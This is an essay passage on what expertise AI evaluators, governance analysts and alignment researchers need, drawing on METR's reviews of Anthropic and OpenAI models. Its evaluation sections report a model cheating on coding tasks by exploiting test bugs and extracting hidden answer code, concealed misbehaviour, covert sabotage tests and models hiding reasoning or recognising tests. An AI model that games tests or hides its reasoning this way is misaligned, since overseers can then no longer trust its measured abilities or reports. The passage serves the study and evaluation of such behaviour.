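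| Task | What the evaluator produces | What a specialist in doubt would do | What the evaluator mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | An argument about which dangers matter | Ask colleagues | Interactional expertise in the danger, such as biology or hacking |
| Building tasks and test software | Working software | Run it and look for faults | Contributory expertise in evaluation |
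| Elicitation | Conditions in which the model does its best | Try other conditions | Contributory expertise in evaluation, plus information from the company |
| Scoring runs | Marks, and a rule for doubtful cases | Reread the run, then argue about the rule | Contributory expertise in evaluation |
| Interpreting the result | A written judgement | Ask colleagues, or run a harder test | Contributory expertise in evaluation and interactional expertise in the danger |
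| Reviewing a company's risk report | A written critique | Question the people who did the work | Interactional expertise in the company's own practice |

Like Collins, evaluators usually aren't responsible for the final decision, because the company decides whether to release the model. But they are responsible for their own measurements, as Barish was for his detector.

People can be practitioners of evaluation without having trained a frontier model. Company staff also run evaluations, but outsiders can learn to run them by doing it, and they can hardly learn frontier training that way.

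### Choosing and building tests

Expertise affects even what evaluators choose to test. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2022. She told TIME in 2024 that METR tests whether models can act autonomously partly because this takes less specialised expertise than testing for biological risks. Her other reason was the danger of an AI that acted fully independently, since nobody could simply turn it off. Both reasons are sensible, but if every group tested only for dangers it already had the expertise to assess, some would go untested.

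METR's best-known measurement shows what building a test involves. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR records how often a model succeeds at each task and fits a curve that relates success to the time a person needs. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. One way to write such a curve is

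p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time at tasks four times as long.

The curve's builders need easy tasks that the model can do and hard ones that it cannot, because without failures the estimate has no upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

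Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the benchmark's tasks. Every task must be scorable by a computer, which rules out much of the open-ended work people do. None involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR had already listed these differences from real work. Witkin adds that the people whose completion times set the human baseline are a small, biased sample of the METR researchers' peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

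That goes too far, since a flawed measure can still show that one model does much longer tasks than another. Many of his points are fair, though, and he could make them from the published method without building a test. Acting on them requires practitioners to write longer and messier tasks, find skilled people to attempt them and devise a way to score the results.

### Elicitation

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if a better prompt would have produced a pass. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and it usually involves some or all of these steps.

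1. The evaluators obtain a version of the model that will not refuse, since a refusal hides the ability they want to measure. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
2. They set up a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, lets it run commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. OpenAI supplied METR with a setup guide for its own harness.
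3. They search for the prompts that produce the best results, and add tools that suit the task.
4. They may spend more computation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions taking a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4 could do many hour-long software tasks reliably with expensive methods of this sort, although Anthropic had often seen it make clear errors on tasks of more than tens of minutes.
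5. They may train the model further on skills that the task requires. TIME's example is searching through a large number of files for relevant information.
6. They ask the company whether they have missed anything. METR asks companies to confirm that its access is enough to match the best performance they have seen internally, that the model has no abilities that depend on undisclosed tools or settings, and that no training has aimed at silently reducing a relevant ability.

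The harness alone could change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 95% with one that uses the model developer's own features for managing context.

Someone comparing models has reason to use the lower figure, because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. An evaluator who wants to know the most harm a model could do needs the higher figure, which is 35 points above the standard harness's result. In this example, the extra performance comes from features that the model's developer designed, so even an evaluator skilled at elicitation might need the developer's help.

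A written guide helps somewhat, but the scientists who failed to copy the TEA laser did so even with a circuit diagram. Evaluators seldom know in advance which prompt or tool will make a difference, so they have to try them, and their guesses improve with practice. This is the main reason for calling elicitation contributory expertise. Elicitation does not require experience of training a frontier model, although the fifth step requires some skill in training, which people can practise on small models.

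Insiders also get elicitation wrong. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.6's score with a hidden space for reasoning as roughly the most the model could do. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that extra training could probably raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

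### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differed because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

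METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). The top of that range is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gave over 270 hours, at least 20 times the first estimate.

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators discard the four cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the task falls beyond the model's 50% time horizon, exactly on it or within it. If the model cheats every time, discarding those attempts leaves no data, which happened to METR on several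 of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Detecting cheating takes contributory expertise in evaluation. An evaluator has to read what the model did, know how the task was supposed to work and recognise when the model got a correct answer by cheating. The people who built the task are well placed to do this, but they may also be partly responsible for the cheating, since METR thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

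Choosing the rule for counting exploits is more a matter of argument. An employer who wants working software has reason to count an exploit as a failure, because the job remains undone. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its test environment might count the same exploit as a dangerous success. A security specialist who had never built a benchmark could contribute usefully to this discussion if they knew enough about how the tests work. But only someone who had examined the runs would know that discarding the cheating attempts would remove many of the longest tasks, so practical knowledge affects which rules are worth considering.

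The choice also affects how the model ranks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far above both. METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement, but it published them all, so readers with a different purpose can choose another rule.

To interpret the result, METR had to rely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This evidence is weaker than a clean measurement would have been, because the scores came from the company under assessment and relying on the trend meant assuming that it had continued.

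METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught it concealing misbehaviour and shared the incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. That inference depends partly on how OpenAI trains its models. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought, because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to act on them without writing them down. An evaluator can't tell from outside tests whether a company trains against the chain of thought, and has to ask the company.

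### Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, was very low but not fully negligible. It defined sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the report. This is close to peer review, in which Collins thought people judge mainly by interactional expertise, and METR's reviewers came from outside Anthropic.

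The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment assessments and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. They asked Anthropic to complete the checklist of assumptions they expected its argument to depend on, then followed up on five subjects. The review ran from 20 August to late October 2025.

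One of those questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The pressure mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model trained under such pressure might leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning without needing any elaborate plan to do so.

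The exchange resembles Collins asking Barish about power recycling, since in both cases an outsider asked about an assumption that the insiders had passed over. The parallel isn't exact, because METR's reviewers did not have to think of the question on the spot. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated GPT-5. A checklist can give some expertise to people who could not have written it, but they would still need enough fluency to notice when a company's answer is too short.

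METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, meaning the computation that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. Anthropic shared these estimates because its case rested partly on continuity with earlier models. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to test whether the company had misrepresented anything, but had interviewed only one when it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers either, so its readers had to trust its account of them.

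METR agreed that the risk was low. A draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic addressed METR's objections. But METR tested the reasoning more thoroughly than the facts. Physicists who review papers seldom repeat the experiment either, but they can expect that another laboratory might, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the training of Claude.

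METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and was more critical, though it again agreed with the overall conclusion. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. One was about a scan Anthropic had run to check whether any training environments rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and described a basic human check of those, which largely satisfied METR.

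The reviewers' two major objections drew more on their own expertise. They thought the alignment tests were weaker than Anthropic claimed, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. They also thought Anthropic had too little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, which anyone could have observed without the unredacted report.

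METR's access has varied since. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to go on for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had 11 weeks with internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and staff interviews. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic planned stronger safeguards once AI allowed it to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and its own best guess was about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR agreed that catastrophic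 risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed that threshold.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to METR's reading of the test scores. One of the models came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he thought progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Ord's fluency was enough to make this argument, and he did not need to have trained a model. But the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the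 evaluators found most informative, and adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Even an outsider as fluent as METR's staff could not settle the disagreement without seeing the evidence.

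### Access or expertise?

Evaluators disagree about whether access or expertise limits their work more. In a 2024 online discussion, METR said that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. It said it could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company. But it thought access was especially likely to be the obstacle in less laborious work, such as commenting on a company's proposed safety policy or going through a checklist of good practice.

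By September 2026 METR was complaining of a shortage of talent rather than money. Business Standard reported that Barnes had told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding. METR then had about 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different tasks and different years. A company can block a review by withholding documents, however fluent the reviewers are. Building long tasks and eliciting a model's best performance take many hours of skilled work, so a shortage of practitioners delays this work even when access is good. METR's access also improved in the meantime. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, records that METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hiring could naturally have become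 the constraint once companies gave more access, though Barnes's remark doesn't specify which skills METR could not find.

Other evaluators are still short of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, was promised five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Having more evaluators would not by itself change that, although a larger team could do more in four days.

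Former employees of frontier companies may find it easier to get both access and expertise, but there seems to be no published count of senior evaluators who once worked at these companies. Beth Barnes is one evaluator who did. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and at OpenAI she tested code models for misalignment before release. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need people with expertise, whose careers will probably have crossed with those of company staff.

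Even if many evaluators had worked at the companies, that would not show that evaluators need company experience. The field is small, and for years the companies employed many of the people interested in testing large models, so former employees would be common among evaluators whether or not the experience had helped them. It also would not show how current their knowledge is. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, and Collins was wrong about the underground detector after missing most of the physicists' meetings for a shorter time. Barnes and her colleagues probably owe their knowledge of current training more to regular contact with people who do it than to past jobs at the companies. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts company staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Collins says outsiders become fluent through this kind of contact,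 and METR discloses it as a possible conflict of interest.

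## What governance analysts need

METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, but a government would still have to decide what to do about it. Governance analysts work on such decisions by proposing rules, estimating what the rules would achieve and telling officials what specialists think. Whether they need to know how companies train models depends on which part of the decision they are working on.

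Collins and Evans divide a public decision that involves science into two phases. The technical phase deals with what is true, and the political phase deals with what people want and what to do. The phases alternate. Political choices set a question, specialists answer it, and further political choices determine what happens next. These may raise another technical question.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* offers some ways to tell the political phase from the technical phase. People earn a say in the political phase by having a stake in the outcome, and in the technical phase by having relevant expertise. A vote, a survey or a solicitor can represent stakeholders, but a proxy can exercise a skill only if the proxy has it too.

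Collins and Evans say politicians may reject expert advice but must not pretend it doesn't exist or misrepresent it. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (2010), Collins, Weinel and Evans add that officials should ask as many technical questions as is reasonable and publicise the answers before making the decision, which is always political.

The table sorts an analyst's main tasks by phase. The phases are Collins and Evans's, but their application to AI governance is an inference.

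| Task | Phase | What the analyst mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Political | Knowledge of what the public and its representatives want |
| Choosing which specialists to ask | Technical | Interactional expertise in the fields that might matter |
| Drafting a rule | Both | Contributory expertise in drafting, and interactional expertise in whatever the rule covers |
| Estimating the rule's effect | Technical | Interactional expertise to frame the question, plus a specialist's calculation |
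| Reporting how far experts agree | Technical | Interactional expertise in the field concerned |

### Setting goals

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* uses a thought experiment to show why setting goals doesn't require technical expertise. Suppose London financiers had bought the sheep farms of the Cumbrian fells, in north-west England, just before fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated them, and had kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would immediately have gained the owners' right to a say in what happened to the sheep, but only the farmers would have known anything about sheep.

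A goal can also be legitimate when the technical argument goes against it. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and colleagues discuss the Brent Spar, an oil installation that campaigners stopped from being sunk at sea. All sides eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage than dismantling it on land. Collins and colleagues still consider keeping the sea pure a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody presents it as a technical finding. Countries face a similar choice over whether to accept slower releases of AI models in return for a lower risk of disaster. Specialists can estimate the risk, but training models does not give anyone a better claim to say how much risk is acceptable.

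People who set goals without technical advice may ask for things that nobody can deliver. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared laws and policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research and found several such demands. For example, policymakers wanted developers to protect personal data, but researchers had no robust way to stop a language model from revealing it under attack. This is a reason for policymakers to check a goal with specialists before writing it into law, while still choosing the goal themselves.

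Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, gives the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. A legislature could easily require them, but he thinks lawmakers should leave the technical standard to the profession and that a law passed without the profession's involvement would be impossible to enforce. Reich is a political philosopher with no technical training who worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025.

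### The sheep farmers

Collins and colleagues use "technical formulation" to mean working out which kinds of expertise a question needs. After Chernobyl, government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage contaminated sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal that mattered, including how sheep behave on the fells and where the rainwater goes. They had also long kept sheep near the Sellafield nuclear site. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

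Collins and colleagues trace the mistake to how the scientists framed the problem. The scientists asked how long radioactive isotopes last and how they interact with soil and plants, which left the farmers with nothing to contribute. If they had asked how to farm sheep on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been obvious people to consult. Contributory expertise in their own field did not protect the scientists from this mistake. They lacked interactional expertise in hill farming and apparently did not want to acquire it.

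Collins and Evans argue that when two groups have to combine what they know, only one needs to be fluent in the other's language, and that group must take responsibility for combining the knowledge properly. The farmers, for example, did not need to learn physics. If neither group takes on that role, somebody fluent in both languages can speak for the group that is being ignored. Collins and Evans suggest that Wynne or a Greenpeace scientist could have done this for the farmers.

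A team of engineers from AI companies could make a similar mistake. If they treat the safety of a medical chatbot as a question about the model, they may never ask the nurses who know when patients misreport their symptoms. There is a little evidence that AI policy proposals leave such people out. In a comment on *Some talent needs in AI governance*, a forum post about hiring, a judge of an AI policy contest wrote that their most frequent criticism was that entrants had not considered who would have to follow the rules, or whether they could comply.

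Inviting everyone to comment would help, but somebody would still have to decide which replies show relevant experience. Collins and colleagues point out that politicians and the public have chosen experts badly, as in the MMR case, and that scientists have too, as in the case of the sheep farmers. They would give the job to practitioners from the field together with social scientists who understand how science works, and they call these people "the Owls" because owls can turn their heads to look both ways. A governance analyst with enough fluency could be one of them.

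### A controversy that was already over

By 1994 a clinical trial had shown that the antiretroviral drug AZT reduced the transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies, by about half according to Weinel (2008) in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*. In late 1998 the South African government shelved plans for pilot programmes, arguing that it should spend the money on education to prevent infection instead. People could dispute that priority, but it was a political reason. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian observed that such arguments about resources "left science unscarred".

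In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. He told the upper house of parliament that a large body of scientific literature described AZT as dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read it on the internet. His reading had started with a manuscript by a lawyer, Anthony Brink, who quoted research on the drug's risks and deliberately left out its benefits. Mbeki also seems to have used websites run by a small group who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

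According to Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, Mbeki then set up a panel in 2000 with equal numbers of denialists and mainstream scientists, which made a tiny minority look like half of a debate. The courts forced the government to provide AZT in 2003. Weinel estimates that a national programme could have prevented 105,000 infections over three years, by halving the 70,000 infections in babies each year. The estimate assumes that the programme would have reached every mother from the start, so the true figure is probably lower, but could still be in the tens of thousands.

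Some of the denialists had impressive credentials. INGSA (2017), the international network for government science advice, describes the best known of them, Peter Duesberg, as a Berkeley professor with a distinguished career in research on viral causes of cancer. Checking his qualifications would not have shown that specialists had rejected his claims about AIDS years earlier.

Weinel proposes four tests of whether a public controversy reflects a real scientific one. He thinks policymakers should disregard any controversy that fails even one of them.

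1. The claim must connect with existing science. South Africa's health minister once sent provincial health departments a book chapter that attributed HIV to the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA. That fails immediately.
2. The person who starts the controversy must have relevant expertise, with or without a certificate.
3. Somebody must have done work that supports the claim. Andrew Wakefield, who raised the alarm about the MMR vaccine in 1998, probably knew enough about the subject, in Weinel's view. But his paper on 12 children said that it had not proved a link between the vaccine and their condition.
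4. Specialists must still be arguing about the claim.

Weinel rejects the AZT controversy as genuine on the second test, because Mbeki had only primary source knowledge. He had briefly consulted some scientists, but stayed in touch only with those who agreed with him. This verdict is right, but Mbeki could reply that he was only passing on the doubts of qualified scientists like Duesberg. The fourth test is a better answer to that reply, because Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper concluding that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and it came out the month after Mbeki's speech.

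The fourth test is the hardest to apply by reading. In 1992 Joseph Weber, the gravitational-wave pioneer, lobbied the US Congress against funding LIGO, claiming that his own, much cheaper detectors were just as sensitive. He had two published papers supporting him, and his opponents had one against him, published that year. A congressional aide who looked up the literature would have thought the dispute was still live. But physicists had already rejected Weber's claims at conferences in the 1980s and had not done so in print because nothing depended on it. The 1992 paper was mainly for Congress. The aide could have learned this only by talking to physicists, and would have needed enough fluency, including some domain-specific discrimination, to tell a settled rejection from a rival's hostility.

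Weinel chose extreme cases and judged them in hindsight. Many disagreements about AI would pass his tests for a genuine controversy, including Toby Ord's with METR over how fast Anthropic was progressing. In such cases, an analyst is more likely to err by presenting one group's opinion as the consensus. Collins and colleagues accuse Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan of doing this when they acted as if economists agreed with their policies.

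### A threshold set in computation

A legal threshold for AI models shows how an analyst's tasks fit together. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

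How many companies should carry these duties, and at what cost, is a political question. But the threshold is only useful if computation is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and judging that requires some knowledge of how companies train models. They first train a model to predict the next word fragment, or token, in an enormous quantity of text. For this stage, engineers often estimate the computation as

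C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters on 7 × 10¹² tokens. The training takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 16% below the EU threshold.

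The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and further training makes its successful methods more likely. Suppose the attempts total 1.2 × 10¹² tokens. Training on them takes another 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 9.84 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Generating the attempts also takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 0.48 × 10²⁴ and brings the total to 10.32 × 10²⁴, over the threshold.

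An engineer could do this arithmetic for the analyst, and could honestly give any of the three totals, depending on what the analyst asked for. To ask for the right one, the analyst must know that companies train models in stages and that the later stages can make them much more capable. Knowing this takes interactional expertise, but not experience of running the training.

Both laws address this problem. A recital to the AI Act counts computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including computation for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), so the model in this example would probably be over the threshold. California's law explicitly counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

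Even a careful count leaves gaps. An analyst could find them by asking people who train models where their latest gains came from and whether the total would reflect those gains.

- **Better methods.** If developers needed a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would be just as capable but well under the EU threshold.
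- **Learning from a larger model.** A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The cost of generating the answers may count, but the wording of the recital does not clearly cover the cost of training the larger model.
- **Computation during use.** A model may do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and takes a vote. None of that is training.
- **Changes by other companies.** Somebody else may fine-tune the model after its release or give it new tools.

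The EU threshold is therefore better as a reason to look at a model than as a measure of how dangerous it is. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question.

How a technical question is framed matters as much here as it did in Cumbria. If an analyst consults only chip experts, the question becomes how to count operations accurately. Evaluators who elicit models' best performance, and companies that adapt other companies' models, would be more likely to ask whether the count is meaningful.

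Analysts can commission some of the remaining work. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a research organisation in London, mentions a forecast of how many models will exceed various thresholds up to 2028, which would help to estimate how many developers a rule would affect. GovAI also surveyed experts on thresholds for advanced AI. The experts generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set the thresholds, but an analyst should not report this as agreement on a number.

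Enforcement is harder to commission. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method to verify whether somebody was training a large model, though researchers had proposed chips that would report or limit their own computation. If regulators have to rely on a developer's own total for the computation it used, they need staff who know which stages of training the developer might have left out.

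### Engineers or officials?

Reuel and colleagues want more technical experts inside governing institutions to help set priorities, turn broad aims into workable rules and check whether companies comply. The gaps they found between policy and research support this only partly, because an official in regular contact with researchers could notice that a law depends on a tool that doesn't exist, even without having built such tools. The case for employing people who have built systems is strongest for enforcement and testing, where an institution has to do the technical work itself.

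*Some talent needs in AI governance* gives more weight to institutional knowledge. It draws on interviews, probably from 2023, with a small number of people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals, and such people were scarce. The work requires a sense of which policies are worth having and detailed knowledge of how a government or company makes decisions, including how its real procedures differ from the official ones. Knowing the real procedures sounds like tacit knowledge, which people probably acquire mainly by working in or near the institution. In Collins's terms, these employers were looking for contributory expertise in government, along with some understanding of how developers train advanced models.

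The interviews also support the other view. There was a particular shortage of technical researchers who could deal with questions nobody had clearly defined, such as how good AI training spread across many small computer clusters would become. Organisations could contract out well-defined technical work, but not questions like this, because clarifying the question was part of the job.

The employers thought junior researchers spent too much effort finding out which organisations were working on what, since this was easy to learn. This need not contradict Collins, who considers knowledge of a field's members important and slow to acquire, because knowing where people work is much easier than knowing whose results to trust.

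GovAI's report supports both sides too. It describes expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, as "normally uncomfortably scarce", but also describes urgent demand for people who do not do research, such as programme managers and policy engagement staff. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places on its three-month fellowships, so many people want to enter the field. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI trains people for these jobs, so it has an interest in describing a shortage. Its figures do not show which skills the fellows went on to use. A survey of how well officials with different backgrounds do the work would be better evidence, but none seems to exist.

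The US AI Safety Institute, for example, employed both kinds of staff. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was responsible for developing tests of models, while Reich worked on governance, including professional norms. The institute had to decide what kind of international network to build. Reich could see a case for a network of democracies, which would exclude China, and for one based on shared science, which would admit any government that wanted to join. He thought such decisions called for people who combined technical and policy skills. The choice is mainly political, but it depends partly on the technical question of whether sharing tests of dangerous abilities would give away anything harmful.

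Institutions that lack technical staff may have to rely on the companies they oversee. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the companies' policy staff understand the technology deeply and can tell officials whether a proposal is realistic. But they have different incentives from the public's representatives, and Toner says their account of the technology often differs from what their own researchers and engineers think. Officials and analysts who talk only to a company's policy staff may therefore become fluent in discussing the technology without learning how the people who train the models talk about it.

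## What academic alignment researchers need

Academic alignment researchers do technical work of their own, whereas governance analysts mostly judge other people's. Some prove theorems about how learning systems behave, some work on interpretability, which uses a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers, and some train small models and study the results. In Collins's terms, they already have contributory expertise. But few of them have trained a model like those at the frontier AI companies, which are the models they most want to make safer. They need to know how much of the companies' practice they must understand to produce results a company could use.

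What academic alignment researchers need to know about how companies train models depends on the kind of result they produce. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, so a theorist mainly needs to find out whether they do. If she has proved something about models that train on a fixed mixture of data, for example, she needs to know that developers may change the mixture. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how its staff trained an open model, reports that when an earlier model fell behind on maths and code, the staff built new datasets and added them partway through training. Somebody who trains models could have told her this in one conversation. Interpretability researchers need to know more, including whether companies build their models in the same way as the open models that researchers study. Researchers who propose new training methods need to know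 the most, because a method is only useful if it works with everything else the company does to the model.

### Carrying a skill into another field

A researcher who applies her practical skill in training small models to a company's problem would be using technical referred expertise, which Collins and colleagues say also requires interactional expertise in the company's practice. Without that, she can't tell which parts of her experience still apply.

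Some scientists doubt that fluency matters so much. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* would rather have a physicist from another field referee a gravitational-wave paper than a sociologist who could talk like a specialist, because he thought experience of doing physics and general skills in mathematics, instruments and data would matter more. He also complained that Collins and Evans had left referred expertise undeveloped. Collins and colleagues have since made interactional expertise a condition of referred expertise. This partly answers him, since a physicist from another field who could also talk like a specialist would presumably be a better referee than either of his candidates.

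The evidence is mixed. In Collins's 2015 test, physicists from outside the field answered questions about it much less well than he did, but the test didn't include checking calculations, which physicists would do best. Something similar probably holds in AI. An academic who trains small models might find a statistical mistake in a company's paper sooner than a fluent policy analyst would, but not know whether the result matters for the company's next model.

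*They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (Collins and Sanders, 2007) discusses interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions in sciences where they had never done research, and the scientists doing that research had to accept the decisions. Collins and Sanders conclude that the directors managed this with interactional and referred expertise. Two interviews can't show how good the decisions were. A director also has an advantage over an academic, because everybody on the project has a reason to talk to the director.

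An academic who can't have such conversations could supply her method as a deliverable. Collins and colleagues point out that any shared understanding must then come from the recipients, which is easy for a general scientific service because the specialists receiving it probably know enough about it already. A new training method is less familiar, so someone at the company would have to learn how it works before fitting it into the training.

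### A method that works on an open model

Suppose an academic wants a model to admit when a question has no answer instead of making one up. She can write 5,000 example conversations in which the model does this and fine-tune an openly released 32-billion-parameter model on them without a company's resources. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that releases its models in full, announced in *OLMo 2 32B* that researchers can fine-tune a model of this size on a single machine with Nvidia's H100 chips. A machine with eight of these chips costs about $24 an hour, so a day of fine-tuning costs less than $600.

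She then tests the model on 500 questions that have answers and 500 that don't. Before the fine-tuning, it made up answers to 200 of the unanswerable ones, and now it makes up 50. It also declines 10 answerable questions that it used to get right, but the overall result would make a respectable paper.

Now suppose that a company's users ask 10,000 questions, of which only 100 have no answer. The company has already trained its model not to invent answers, so the model does so for only four of those 100. If the method again removes three-quarters of the invented answers and loses 2% of the good ones, it prevents three invented answers and loses 198 good ones. That is 66 good answers lost for every invented one prevented, whereas on the academic's test the method prevented 15 invented answers for every good one it lost. A company might still accept this where an invented answer could kill somebody,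 but not for general use.
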